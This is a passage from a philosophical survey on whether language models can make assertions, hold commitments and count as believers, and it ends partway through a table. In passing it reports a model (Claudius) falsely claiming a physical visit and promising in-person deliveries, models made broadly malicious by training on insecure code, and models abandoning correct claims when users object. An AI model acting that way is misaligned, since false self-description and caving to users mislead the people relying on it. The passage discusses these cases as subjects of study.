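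Kaczmarski (2026), in *Was This Trip Really Necessary?*, replies that Suther's argument is circular. Suther knows that life has a purpose because organs can fail, but he knows that organs can fail only because he already takes them to serve life's purpose. People do say that a kidney failed, but they also say that a stone failed to survive a hammer blow, without thinking that the stone was trying to survive. Kaczmarski takes both remarks to mean that if survival is the aim, then the kidney or the stone failed, which leaves open whose aim it is.

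This circularity may not defeat Suther's account. Brandom's defenders admit that he explains norms in terms of other norms, and Suther could say the same about the purposes of living things. But even if he is right about plants, he hasn't explained how anything can be true or false. Suppose a lost hiker wrongly believes that there is a village round the next bend. The belief keeps her walking, and a rescue party finds her just in time. Her false belief helped her survive, so the standard that makes it false can't be the standard by which a plant does well or badly.

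Suther says that people live in the light of social norms, which they can dispute, and he doesn't claim that biology alone provides the norms of reasoning. But then social life makes Nadia's claim about the pipe correct or incorrect, and being alive is at most a precondition for taking part. He still has to show that it is a precondition, and a stake in one's own survival doesn't seem to be what makes people answerable for claims about copper. A company can be a landlord and be bound by its lease, although it isn't an organism. Suther could fairly reply that there are living people behind every company, who can lose their jobs.

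Kaczmarski's position gives little support for attributing beliefs and understanding to language models. He holds that standards exist only if someone sets them, so a model could be subject to a standard only if an agent with intentions had set it. He leaves open which things have intentions. Brandom can't adopt this view as it stands, because he explains intentions in terms of social practices and not the other way round.

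### Two readings of Hegel

Suther and Brandom both take themselves to be following Hegel, but they disagree about whether a machine could think because they find the source of norms in different parts of his philosophy. Suther thinks that norms begin with life and that human reason is the most developed form of what living things were already doing, while Brandom thinks that norms begin when people recognize one another as able to bind themselves. Kaczmarski notes that Suther also disagrees with Robert Pippin, another well-known reader of Hegel. Hegel compares human beings to amphibians because they live both as physical bodies and as subjects who respond to reasons. Pippin accepts a lasting tension between the two, whereas Suther thinks that the living body of a rational animal is already a source of meaning.

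Hegel's story of the master and the bondsman can support either reading. It begins with a fight to the death, in which the bondsman gives in because he is afraid of dying. Something that couldn't die couldn't be frightened into serving anyone or prove its independence by risking its life, which supports Suther's reading. But Brandom treats the fight as an extreme example of commitment. Someone who risks her life for a principle shows that the principle is more important to who she is than staying alive. People make smaller sacrifices of the same sort all the time, such as giving up a claim because it conflicts with another.

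If Brandom is right, a speaker must have something to lose, though not necessarily her life. Nadia can lose her entitlement to call the pipe copper, and Tom's willingness to take her word next time. A language model can also reach a point in a conversation where it has to give up at least one of two claims. It loses something only if the claims were its own, which depends on whether it is answerable for them, not on whether it is alive.

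*Asymmetric Communication* is sceptical about models, but it sides with Brandom on this question. It objects that models don't keep score, which would be a serious problem if true but has nothing to do with biology. Experiments on how well models track commitments bear directly on this objection, but they could not show that a model had the kind of life Suther requires.

Plevrakis (2024), in *Can AI be a subject like us?*, draws on Hegel's *Philosophy of Mind* to argue that AI is already partly "conscious", as Hegel uses the term, but doesn't yet have intelligence or a mind. On this reading, Hegel's philosophy leaves open the formal possibility of artificial subjects like us, meaning that its concepts don't exclude them, but only empirical research can find out whether they are really possible. This claim is modest, but it contradicts Suther's view that Hegel makes artificial life a precondition,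 unless the research shows that only living things can do what subjects do.

Plevrakis adds that if artificial subjects became technically feasible, people would have a duty to support their development from the beginning, as they do when they welcome children into families and societies. The comparison fits Brandom's reading well, because adults help a child become a speaker by treating her as one before she is. Suther could object that a child has something to lose from birth, before she can speak.

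## Can a language model assert something and answer for it?

A robot that could pick up the pipe and scratch it might still say something false about it. Poibeau argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that debates about how a model's words refer to things leave this problem largely unresolved, because a model can refer to the right thing and still get the facts wrong. Drawing on Brandom, Poibeau focuses instead on assertion, commitment and accountability.

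Assertion is central because Brandom treats a belief as the kind of commitment people undertake when they assert something, and holds that even unspoken beliefs require the ability to make claims. So if a language model can't assert anything, it has no beliefs in this sense, however well it reasons.

### What an assertion commits someone to

Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, distinguishes two ways of understanding the commitment. The philosopher Charles Peirce compared asserting something to signing an affidavit. The speaker accepts a penalty if what she says is false, even if the penalty is only that people trust her less. For Brandom, the speaker takes on a duty to answer appropriate challenges or take the claim back, as Nadia does with her claim about the pipe.

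Someone can accept a penalty for being wrong without accepting a duty to give reasons. Suppose a friend tells the tenant, "I'll eat my hat if you don't get your deposit back." If she asks for his reasons, he can apparently say "Just wait and see." Shapiro uses a similar example to argue that Peirce's account doesn't explain why asserters owe others reasons. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, thinks that an asserter takes on both the risk and the duty, and contrasts asserting with guessing. If the friend says "I guess it's refundable" and the tenant asks "Is that true?", he can reply that he has no idea. He can't give that reply so easily if he has told her that it is refundable.

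By this test, a model that tells the tenant her deposit is refundable behaves like an asserter. When she asks whether that is true, it gives reasons or changes its answer, though some models back down too easily. But just as someone can pay a bill he doesn't owe, a model might answer challenges without being obliged to.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that models are under no such obligation:

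1. To assert something is to do something for which one is responsible.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything.

Ethicists worry about a "responsibility gap", where a machine does harm and it would be unfair to blame any person for it. Sparrow and Flenady think a testimony gap comes with it. If a machine's statement is nobody's testimony, it gives people no reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for it, and often nobody is well placed to do that. Their example is autonomous weapons. Many people object to machines that decide whom to kill, but it would hardly be better if a machine only listed targets and soldiers attacked them as a matter of routine, because nobody would have vouched for the list.

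Sparrow and Flenady compare a machine's outputs with the squawks of Brandom's parrot. A user who has found a model right a hundred times can infer that it will probably be right again, much as she would trust a thermometer. But she draws that inference herself, and she is responsible if it turns out badly.

This seems right about bare reports. A model's output usually includes reasons too, though, and people can accept some reasons without anyone vouching for them. If the model's answer is that the deposit is refundable because of a clause on page four, the tenant can read the clause. Similarly, nobody has to trust the person who wrote a mathematical proof once a computer has checked it. The gap matters more when the tenant can't check the answer, for example if it is that local courts usually side with tenants.

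### Faces and remorse

Sparrow and Flenady's own argument that machines can't be responsible comes from Wittgenstein. They hold that we can call something responsible only if we can make sense of its feeling remorse, of our punishing it, and of our feeling remorse for having blamed it unjustly. We look at people's faces and listen to their voices to tell whether they feel remorse or are only irritated at being caught. If someone said that a machine resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse, we would not know how to find out whether it was true.

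Sparrow and Flenady are describing how the concept of remorse works, not setting a test that each person has to pass, so a person whose face is paralysed is not a counterexample. A robot with a lifelike face is a harder case for them. If an expressive face were enough for responsibility, engineers could make a machine responsible by giving it one. If it weren't enough, because the robot might only be imitating remorse, then responsibility depends on something else too, and they would need to say what.

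People can take back a claim without remorse. Nadia had nothing to be sorry for when she withdrew her claim about the pipe. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots apologize simply because they echo what people say, and that there are reasons to doubt that they are agents who could really apologize. They may well be right, but a model doesn't have to be sorry to withdraw a claim about a deposit.

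Sparrow and Flenady say that their main argument doesn't depend on faces or remorse. Anyone who thinks, for whatever reason, that machines can't be moral agents can accept their second premise, and most people who write about the ethics of AI hold that view.

### Does an asserter have to be a moral agent?

Their argument is valid only if "responsible" means the same thing in both premises. Most writers on AI ethics agree that machines can't be morally responsible, which roughly means that it makes no sense to blame them for harm. But Brandom's account of assertion mainly requires that a speaker answer challenges or retract. Suppose an eight-year-old says there is a fox in the garden. Her brother can fairly ask how she knows, and she should take the claim back if the animal turns out to be a cat, but nobody would blame her for the mistake.

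Sparrow and Flenady could reply that Brandom treats judging and acting as commitments of the same kind. People do criticize one another for careless claims, and a doctor may lose her job for making one. But this shows only that some assertions are also moral acts, not that a speaker that can't be blamed can't make assertions.

They also connect speech with action. They say ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured, but it can't stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to. Engineers can solve the first problem by giving a machine brakes. Whether anyone can hold it responsible is harder to settle, and again depends on what "responsible" means. A machine that could explain why it drove through a red light, and accept that its reason was a bad one, would be answerable in a way that a runaway lorry isn't, even if everyone blamed the manufacturer.

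Floridi and colleagues say that a model which outputs "Paris is the capital of France" has made no commitment that it is prepared to defend or that anyone can hold it responsible for. Models will defend that claim, at least in the sense of giving evidence for it, so the dispute is about whether anyone can hold them responsible for it.

### Who told the tenant?

Suppose the tenant asks her question in a chat window on her letting agency's website, and the model replies, "Your deposit is refundable if you move out in March." Philosophers disagree about who, if anyone, has asserted this.

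The agency is an obvious candidate. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) discusses a proposal of this kind made by Philip Nickel in 2013. In Nickel's example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. When she asks for the flour, the request is her father's. On this view, the agency speaks through the model, which is only its proxy.

The proposal works best when an organization has agreed in advance to stand by whatever a system writes, as a police department might with automatic traffic fines. It works badly for a general-purpose chatbot. The company that made the chatbot knows nothing about the tenant's deposit, so when she pastes in her lease, it is hard to see whose claim the chatbot could be passing on.

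Williams and Bayne take a further objection from *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn 2025), which also discusses proxies. Someone who reads out another person's script only passes on that person's assertions, but someone free to speak for another person in her own words makes her own claims about what that person thinks, so she must be able to assert things. Nobody at the agency wrote a script about this tenant's lease, so the model is more like the speaker who uses her own words, and calling it a proxy doesn't settle whether it can assert anything.

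*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that the commitments people take on in speech are always directed at a particular person. If a friend tells the tenant that her deposit is refundable, she is the one entitled to ask him why. If the agency's chatbot gives her a bad answer, the agency may compensate her, but no one would owe her the reasons for that answer.

Butlin and Viebahn think that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and that the agents the asserter deals with must be able to sanction it. A base model fails the first requirement because it has only learned to continue text. Further training for correct answers may give a model's outputs the right function, but they think that nobody can sanction the model. On their view, the model told the tenant nothing, though the agency may have told her something by using it.

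Williams and Bayne prefer an answer in between. When a parent asks a toddler what she did today and she says "Zoo!", this is a little like telling someone something, but she probably doesn't understand what telling involves. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, and they think language models do it too, with different strengths and weaknesses. They point out that people complain of "hallucination" when a model answers a question falsely but not when it writes a false sentence in a short story, so people already distinguish the outputs that present something as a fact. Williams and Bayne also mention experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside models that tracked whether a statement was true. By changing this activity, they could make a model treat a false statement as true. That is evidence of something like belief on the inner-state view, though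 it matters less on Brandom's.

Some philosophers object that asserting can't come in degrees, since the friend either told the tenant about the deposit or didn't. But the abilities a speaker needs do come in degrees, and adults hold a four-year-old to some of what she says while letting the rest pass. A different problem with comparing the model to a toddler is that a toddler doesn't owe her parents a defence of "Zoo!", so a model at her stage wouldn't owe the tenant a defence of its answer either.

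In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) thinks that users play a game of make-believe. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary began typing to ELIZA, an early program he wrote to imitate a psychotherapist, and soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion, but Mallory thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. On this view, a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, but users imagine a character who means something by them. People can learn facts through make-believe. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot, and the listener learns where the town is.

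Mallory argues that unless people are pretending, vast numbers of them must be deluded. But they might also be right, or partly right, which is what's in dispute. Mallory also sees no deep difference between ChatGPT and a pocket calculator, except that ChatGPT is a more convincing fiction. Williams and Bayne reject this, and the tenant's conversation is a reason to agree with them. Unlike someone using a calculator, the tenant can argue with the model about its answer, and she doesn't have to imagine that the clause on page nine counts against what it said.

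Sambrotta calls outputs like this one simulated assertions, or "degenerate speech acts". If a man with no authority to marry people pronounces a couple husband and wife, he says the right words but the couple aren't married. In Sambrotta's view, a model's words fail in roughly this way because there is no agent to take on the commitment. This account has an advantage over Mallory's theory because it allows that the tenant may be serious. But it applies only if models can't undertake commitments, and Sambrotta's argument from how developers train them doesn't establish that.

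The five accounts also differ about what would have to change before the model could assert something itself.

| Account | Who asserted that the deposit is refundable? | What would the model need in order to assert it fully? |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy assertion (Nickel) | The agency | The ability to bear ultimate responsibility for its own speech |
| Sanctions (Butlin and Viebahn) | Nobody, unless the agency did so by using the model | Interests that a loss of credibility would damage |
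| Proto-assertion (Williams and Bayne) | The model, but only partially | Fuller versions of abilities that it already has in part |
| Make-believe (Mallory) | Nobody, except a character in the user's game | Intentions and conventions of its own, or another strong reason to count it as a speaker |
| Simulation (Sambrotta) | Nobody | Responsiveness to norms of inference and the capacity to take on commitments |

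One can easily choose among these answers by deciding beforehand what a model is. Schlangen (2025) argues that assertion requires personhood and that models aren't persons, so they produce only "loose talk". Schlangen also sets out the reverse argument, that if assertion requires personhood and models do assert things, then they are persons. Both arguments are valid, so choosing between them requires other evidence about whether models can be bound by what they say.

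### Responding to norms and owning them

Leighton tries to say what such evidence would be. In one example, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. The user says she meant Paris, Texas. The model apologizes and tells her about the town's replica of the Eiffel Tower, which wears a cowboy hat. Leighton counts this response as sensitivity to norms.

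A speaker who is responsible to norms also has to own her claims. In Leighton's view, she must treat them as her own commitments, understand her reasons as a defence of what she said, and recognize, when corrected, that she had committed herself to something false. She must also be someone others can properly trust or blame. Leighton thinks current models meet none of these conditions. Their outputs are "commitment-apt", meaning they can function as commitments in a conversation, but the commitments belong to people.

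Leighton doesn't think that written reasoning or a memory enables a model to answer for what it says. A model may reason that an action is right and then, after a reset, that it is wrong, without any pressure to reconcile the two conclusions. If software supplies the model with its earlier answer, that answer is just more text. A responsible speaker would identify the earlier reasoning as her own, let it constrain what she said next, and deal with any conflict by defending, revising or retracting a claim.

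Researchers could test for much of this. Suppose the agency's model keeps notes, and a week later another tenant with the same lease asks about the clause on page nine. The model finds its note about the first tenant, sees that its answer misled her, and emails her a correction without being asked. Leighton could say that the note merely made the email likely. But if nothing a system does could count as owning a claim, its failure to reconcile two answers isn't evidence that it doesn't own them. Leighton does say that the argument concerns only current systems.

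Leighton thinks models lack something more basic, self-consciousness, meaning an "I" that recognizes itself as making a claim. Brandom requires something similar, since scorekeepers have to keep their own score. But Nadia can acknowledge her commitment just by putting the pipe in the box for copper, without thinking "I have committed myself." A model that never connects today's answer with yesterday's does badly by this standard too. One that regularly sent corrections like the email would do much better. Only experiments can show how often systems with a memory behave like that.

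### What could a sanction be?

Butlin and Viebahn's requirement that others be able to sanction a speaker has three parts, as Williams and Bayne explain it. People must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and that training on human feedback may make some models sensitive to people's assessments. But they think losing credibility could be bad for a system only if the system is conscious or cares about something, and they see little reason to think current chatbots meet either condition.

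They defend the third part with an imaginary thermometer. It has a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, but it seems absurd to say it asserts that the room is at 20 degrees.

People can respond to a model's false answer in at least four ways. One is to correct it, as the tenant did by citing page nine. Ideally, the model then withdraws the claim because of what the clause says.

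The tenant can also stop trusting the model. If she closes the chat and calls a lawyer, the model receives no sign that she has gone. Nadia would notice if Tom began checking everything she said, and she might take more care. A model could respond the same way only if the tenant told it about her doubts or the software gave it a record of complaints. Usually the company notices instead, from poor ratings or falling use.

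The developer may then retrain the model. Retraining can permanently change the model's answers, but it doesn't give the model a reason to change them, so it is more like recalibrating the thermometer than reproaching a speaker. Butlin and Viebahn also require that an asserter be open to sanction by the agents it interacts with, and the people whose ratings guide the training are usually strangers to the tenant.

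Finally, the company can withdraw the model from service. A lawyer who is struck off knows why and probably minds, and other lawyers may be more careful as a result. A model that is no longer running can't respond to anything. Before that, it might have responded to a warning that false answers would lead to its withdrawal, but only if the warning was in the text it was given.

Floridi and colleagues say that rewarding or punishing a language model would be meaningless. That is plausible when the sanction is withdrawal, but much less so when it is correction in conversation, since a model can respond to a correction, and for the right reason. On Brandom's account, correction may also be the sanction that matters most, because a speaker who can't answer an objection loses her entitlement to the claim, whether or not she minds.

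Butlin and Viebahn would say that the thermometer shows why minding matters. But as Williams and Bayne reply, the thermometer lacks more than interests. It can't explain or defend a reading, and it can't switch between reporting a temperature and making one up for a story. Pressing the button gives it no information about what was wrong with the reading. If engineers added all these abilities, it would be less obvious that the thermometer asserted nothing, even if it still didn't mind.

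Interests may still matter for another reason. Marsili points out that the damage a false claim does to a speaker's reputation helps keep people honest. The thought of losing the tenant's trust doesn't ordinarily do this for a model, so its developers have to train it to be careful. This affects how much she should rely on what the model tells her, but it doesn't show that the model tells her nothing.

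### Do people who answer for a model become its authors?

Sparrow and Flenady think people can bring a machine's outputs into the space of reasons by vouching for them. The wider community decides who may vouch, perhaps on the basis of professional standing or a record of good judgment. It can later reverse its decision, as judges do when they depart from earlier rulings and justify doing so to later judges. Because any such arrangement may prove mistaken, Sparrow and Flenady say that people can only plaster over the testimony gap, never fill it.

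Vouching for a model is different from asserting everything it writes, though. Suppose a member of the agency's staff has tested the model on five hundred leases and says it is nearly always right. She has asserted that the model is reliable, and she can defend this with her results. But if the tenant asks her why the deposit is refundable, she can say only that the model said so. Sparrow and Flenady borrow the philosopher John McDowell's distinction between an excuse and a justification. Her answer may excuse her, but it doesn't justify the claim. To justify it, she would have to explain why she relies on the model, much as she might explain why she trusts a thermometer.

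If she instead reads the model's answer, checks it against the lease and sends it to the tenant under her own name, she has asserted that the deposit is refundable. She owes the tenant reasons, and the model has only helped her draft the message. In many conversations with chatbots, nobody takes responsibility for the answer in this way.

Leighton divides responsibility for a model's outputs among the developers who train it, the organizations that decide where to use it and the users who decide when to rely on it. This is a sensible way to allocate blame, but it doesn't commit any of them to showing that this tenant will get her money back. Similarly, an employer may have to pay for an employee's careless advice even though the employer didn't give it.

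*Asymmetric Communication* holds that accountability can't be transferred to machines. This seems right about current models if accountability means taking blame and paying compensation. But when the tenant asks why her deposit is refundable, the model may be the only one able to tell her, while the people who would have to compensate her have never seen her lease. With human speakers, the person who can give the reasons for a claim is usually also someone others can hold responsible for it.

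## Can treating a language model as a believer make it one?

The tenant asks the model for its reasons, and when it gets her lease wrong, she says so and expects a better answer. She treats it as a speaker responsible for its claims. Brandom holds that commitments are social standings that people create by how they treat one another. One might conclude that if enough people treated language models as the tenant does, the models would have commitments, and therefore beliefs.

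### Taking responsibility and being held to it

In *PreHegelian Stages in the History of Normativity*, Brandom traces the idea behind this conclusion to early modern Europe. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf argued that people impose obligations and rights on natural things through their attitudes, and that superiors have authority partly because their subordinates consent to it.

For Kant, anyone who can think has the authority to commit herself just by taking herself to be committed. Brandom compares this with reaching legal adulthood, when a young woman can borrow money or start a business because the law now lets her take on binding obligations. In Kant's view, a thinker has this authority whether or not other people respect it, though they ought to.

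Hegel thought this was only half right, as Brandom (2019), in *Recollection and Recognition*, explains. There is no point in Nadia's taking on a commitment unless she has also allowed somebody to hold her to it. On Hegel's view, Nadia is committed to the pipe's being copper if and only if three conditions hold:

1. Nadia acknowledges the commitment, if only by making the claim.
2. Someone else, such as Tom, attributes the commitment to her.
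3. Nadia and Tom each recognize the other as someone who can take on commitments and hold people to them.

None of these mentions being alive, which is what matters on Suther's reading of Hegel.

Brandom illustrates mutual recognition with chess. Suppose Nadia wants to be a good chess player. She can decide whose opinion counts. If she counts anyone who knows the legal moves, she will qualify easily, and if she counts only grandmasters, she probably never will. But she can't decide what her chosen judges think of her. She is a good player, in the sense she cares about, only if the people she recognizes as good players recognize her as one.

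Brandom's chess example is less helpful than it looks, because a chess program can beat every living grandmaster without recognizing anyone as a good player, and people still call it one. Strength at chess is an ability, so someone alone on a desert island could have it, but she couldn't have standing among players whose opinions of one another's chess count. Brandom has to say that being committed is like having that standing, not like being strong at chess. He has a fair case, since being committed means owing an answer to someone.

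### Why a doll doesn't believe anything

The conclusion that treating a model as a believer makes it one relies on the second condition and ignores the other two. Brandom uses Hegel's term "Mastery" for the mistake of thinking that one party's attitude can create a commitment by itself. The tenant makes this mistake if she thinks the model is committed just because she takes it to be. It would also be a mistake to think the model could commit itself just by writing "I stand by that."

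People can confer some statuses without the recipient doing anything. A banknote, for example, is worth ten pounds because people accept it. But someone who makes a claim has to reconcile it with her other claims, and defend it or give it up. People couldn't give a banknote these obligations just by agreeing that it had them.

A doll is in the same position as the banknote. A child may scold her doll for breaking a promise, and her family may join in, but the doll has neither acknowledged a promise nor treated anyone else as having made one. A thermostat at least responds to the temperature, and people rely on its readings and complain when they are wrong. But it doesn't treat anyone as committed to anything. For example, it works no differently after a tenant tells it that she left the window open.

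A scripted chatbot is a harder case because it can produce all the right words. Suppose the letting agency has one with forty stock replies, including "I stand by what I said" and "Why do you say that?" The question sounds like a request for reasons, and asking someone for reasons is a way of recognizing her. But this chatbot sends the same next line whether the tenant cites page nine or sends a soup recipe. To recognize her, it would have to change what it takes her, or itself, to be committed and entitled to in response to what she says.

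So people can't give something commitments just by talking to it, because it has to contribute something itself. Brandom has not always required this. He says that in *Making It Explicit* he deliberately tried to get as far as he could with other people's attitudes alone, and he compares the result to the Queen's shilling, a coin that enlisted a man who took it from an army recruiter even if he didn't know what taking it meant. On that version, a model that writes "the deposit is refundable" might have committed itself to that claim. The trouble is that the same would apply to the scripted chatbot. Brandom now treats being held responsible as one important part of responsibility, which is incomplete unless the person also acknowledges it.

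More disturbingly, Hegel's version implies that people might lack a status because others refuse to grant it. Courts in slave states refused to hear enslaved people testify against white people. If a person's word binds her only once somebody else treats it as binding, the courts seem to have made their own refusal correct. Wretzel (2017), in *Normative Pragmatism, Interpretationism, and Discursive Recognition*, argues that someone who recognized others in Brandom's way would fail to recognize some people she should recognize. Brandom can answer that a speaker needs recognition only from somebody she recognizes, not from everyone, and that enslaved people recognized one another. This answer is reasonable, but Kant doesn't need it, because he thinks every thinker has from the start the authority to commit herself.

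The same answer would apply to machines. If two models could recognize each other, they would not lose their commitments just because people agreed to ignore them.

### Do models recognize people in return?

*Asymmetric Communication*, published in July 2026, argues that models recognize neither people nor each other. It borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea that communication is complete only when the receiver interprets it. When the tenant reads the model's answer, she keeps score by working out what it implies and deciding whether to accept it, but on this view the model does not keep score.

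The paper defines this one-sided arrangement by three conditions: only humans enforce standards of correctness, only humans are accountable, and a model's output has no standing until people take it up. So even if two models exchange messages for hours, the exchange means nothing until a person reads it or acts on it.

*Asymmetric Communication* maintains that more capable language models still wouldn't have commitments, because having a commitment depends on one's position in a social practice and not on one's behaviour. The position is one in which others can challenge and sanction you, and the paper holds that no test of behaviour can show that a model occupies it. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position.

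Behaviour may not be able to prove that someone has a position, just as watching the tenant cook couldn't show that she was a tenant. But keeping score is something that people do, so it should be possible to check whether a model does it. Suppose the tenant says she will certainly get her deposit back because her landlord promised. The model asks whether he put this in writing, and she says he did, in an email in January. The model replies that the email would be a good reason to expect the money, except that she mentioned signing the lease in February, and the lease says something different. The model has asked her for a reason, given her credit for it, and then used another of her claims against it.

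The tenant can ignore this objection, and on the paper's view it then counts only as a move she has considered and rejected. But Brandom's game has no official scorer. If Tom ignores a good objection from Nadia, he doesn't regain his entitlement on her score, and he may later have to admit that she was right. It is hard to see why the tenant's verdict should be final just because the objection came from a model. A defender of the paper could reply that only people can settle whether the objection was good. But they settle that by comparing the dates on the email and the lease, which the model can also do.

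Models don't always do this well. Many give up good claims as soon as a user objects. A model that always gives way is like Hegel's bondsman, whose recognition was worthless to the master because the bondsman depended on him. A model that can't withhold credit from the tenant isn't really recognizing her when it gives credit. A model that never changed its answer would be no better, because it would give no weight to anyone's objections.

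This suggests testing more than whether a model backs down. Partway through a conversation, researchers could show that a user's claim is false, then ask the model to draft something for her, such as a letter to the landlord. A scorekeeper would leave the claim out, or at least warn her about it. Researchers could also have the model talk to the agency's scripted chatbot and measure how long it keeps asking the chatbot for reasons it never gives.

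### What people now think they are talking to

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026, *Frontiers in Psychology*) reviews evidence that people increasingly attribute minds to models. In a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, participants read a description of consciousness and estimated the probability that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. About two-thirds gave an answer above zero. In a 2025 Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical, and Southern Europeans were more open to the idea.

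These figures don't show that people recognize models in Brandom's sense. Someone who gives a probability of 2% has answered above zero but doesn't think ChatGPT is conscious. Both questions were also about sentience, and someone can demand reasons from a model and expect it to withdraw its mistakes while being certain that it feels nothing. It would be more useful to know how many people think a model that has misled them owes them a correction.

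In the larger survey, a gradual change of tone or an unexpected question seemed to persuade people more often than an expression of sympathy did. Asking someone an unprompted question is at least a step towards recognizing her, though a designer can also add such questions because customers like them.

Shevlin distinguishes attributions that people mean literally from "ironic" ones, such as those we make about characters in a novel. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, evidently meant what he said about the mind of the company's model LaMDA, since he tried to get it legal representation in 2022. Many users of companion apps may be half playing, and some may not know whether they are. The difference matters for Brandom's account too, because a reader who is angry with a character for breaking a promise doesn't expect an apology, so her anger can't help to bind anyone to the promise.

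Companies make the distinction harder to maintain by giving chatbots first-person pronouns and emotional language that encourage people to respond as they would to a person. Shevlin calls such systems "anthropomimetic". If this design partly produces people's attitudes, those attitudes are poor evidence that the chatbots do anything to deserve them.

Language models sometimes accidentally encourage people to attribute too much to them. In 2025 Anthropic had a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine business in its offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would deliver goods to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anyone who expected that delivery was badly mistaken about what Claudius was. But Claudius may still have made a commitment, because people also make promises they can't keep and are at fault for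 it. To find out, a customer would have had to complain and see whether Claudius treated the complaint as a reason to take back the promise and stop making others like it.

### Believing a little, or believing about some things

Shevlin thinks we may be able to take some of these attributions literally without going as far as Lemoine. He proposes that language models are "minimal cognitive agents", with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. A concept like nausea is "deep", because it applies only to creatures with particular bodily mechanisms. Belief is comparatively "shallow", because we usually attribute it to someone based on how they behave over time, whatever is going on inside them. The proposal is easiest to accept for people who already agree with Dennett about the intentional stance, but Shevlin thinks some realists about belief could accept it too.

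He also suggests that states can be more or less like beliefs, depending on things such as how they respond to evidence and how freely they combine with other beliefs in reasoning. Human beliefs vary in these ways too. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but often don't work out who did it or why, so some philosophers place the delusion halfway between believing and imagining. A model's beliefs about the tenant respond to evidence and combine with many other beliefs, but they disappear when the conversation ends, unless the system has a memory. A chess computer's "beliefs" are much less like beliefs, because they concern only the game.

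Shevlin argues, in part, that people already apply words like "belief" to models widely and productively, so it is worth looking for something that human beliefs and those of models have in common. This is another way in which treating models as believers might make it true that they are, but it differs from Hegel's. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim. If they began to say that submarines swim, the meaning of the word would change but the submarines would not. By contrast, when the law lets an eighteen-year-old sign a lease, it changes something about her, because she can now owe rent. Wider use of the word "belief" could make it correct to say that models have beliefs without making any model answerable to anyone.

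It is also harder to assign degrees to commitments than to inner states, since it isn't clear what it would mean for the tenant's model to be 40% bound by its answer. But commitments can be limited in scope. A twelve-year-old can buy sweets but can't take out a mortgage, and her purchase of the sweets is still a full purchase. Similarly, people could recognize a model's claims about what a lease says as commitments, if it can defend and correct them, but not its claims about visiting an address or feeling sad. This fits Shevlin's suggestion that designers might let models claim to have beliefs but not emotions or bodily sensations.

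### Which thing would have the commitment?

Suppose that on Monday the model tells the tenant that her deposit is refundable. On Tuesday her flatmate, who signed the same lease, asks the same model the same question in a new chat, and it answers that the deposit is not. Has anyone contradicted themselves?

That depends on what the speaker is. Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the alternatives he rejects. One is the model itself, the abstract function that the trained weights define. It doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between conversations for anyone to attribute coherent beliefs to it. Another is the hardware, but computers in New York, Texas and California may process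 successive turns of one conversation, and one chip may handle many conversations at once.

Chalmers settles on what he calls a thread, which continues even if the company switches models halfway through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think there is a stronger case for a single model running in a single conversation. On their view, a switch would bring in a second mind.

Chalmers says a system has "quasi-beliefs" if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has beliefs, whether or not it really has them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of conversations with language models and leaves out phenomenology, meaning what experience is like. On the social-practice account, the more important gap is that a conversation thread could have quasi-beliefs without any commitments.

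The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that there is any lasting speaker at all. A model produces its reply one token at a time, and Birch argues that too little connects one step with the next for anything with a mind to persist through them. All that carries over, in his view, is the transcript and the similarity of the weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also stores the results of processing each earlier token and draws on them at every later step. In the model Llama 3 70B, the step after the first 100 tokens uses

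8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions = 64,000

separate links to what came before, each carrying 128 numbers. (A head is a part of the network that moves information between positions.)

This is a good answer to Birch if minds need rich inner connections, but the social-practice account may require less. People remain bound by contracts they have forgotten signing, and in a dispute the court looks at the written contract. Similarly, a transcript might be enough to carry a commitment from one step to the next, as long as there is still something that can be held to that commitment.

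The speaker might instead be the character that a model presents. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and others suggested thinking of chatbots as playing a role, and Shanahan later described them as playing a distribution of characters at once. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a chatbot says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers. The chatbot kept to its public answers, as a scorekeeper would require, but it had never settled on an object, so its claim to have thought of one was false.

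That picture fits the chatbots of 2023 better than today's. According to Beckmann and Butlin, researchers increasingly think that later training gives a model one fairly stable default character, a helpful assistant. Researchers have also found directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. When they trained models to write insecure computer code, the models became broadly malicious in conversations unrelated to code, as if they had adopted a different character. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously the view that a mind belongs to a character, either within one conversation or across all of a model's conversations.

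The two answers about the deposit look different depending on which candidate one chooses.

| Who is committed? | Has anyone contradicted themselves? | What could put it right? |
|---|---|---|
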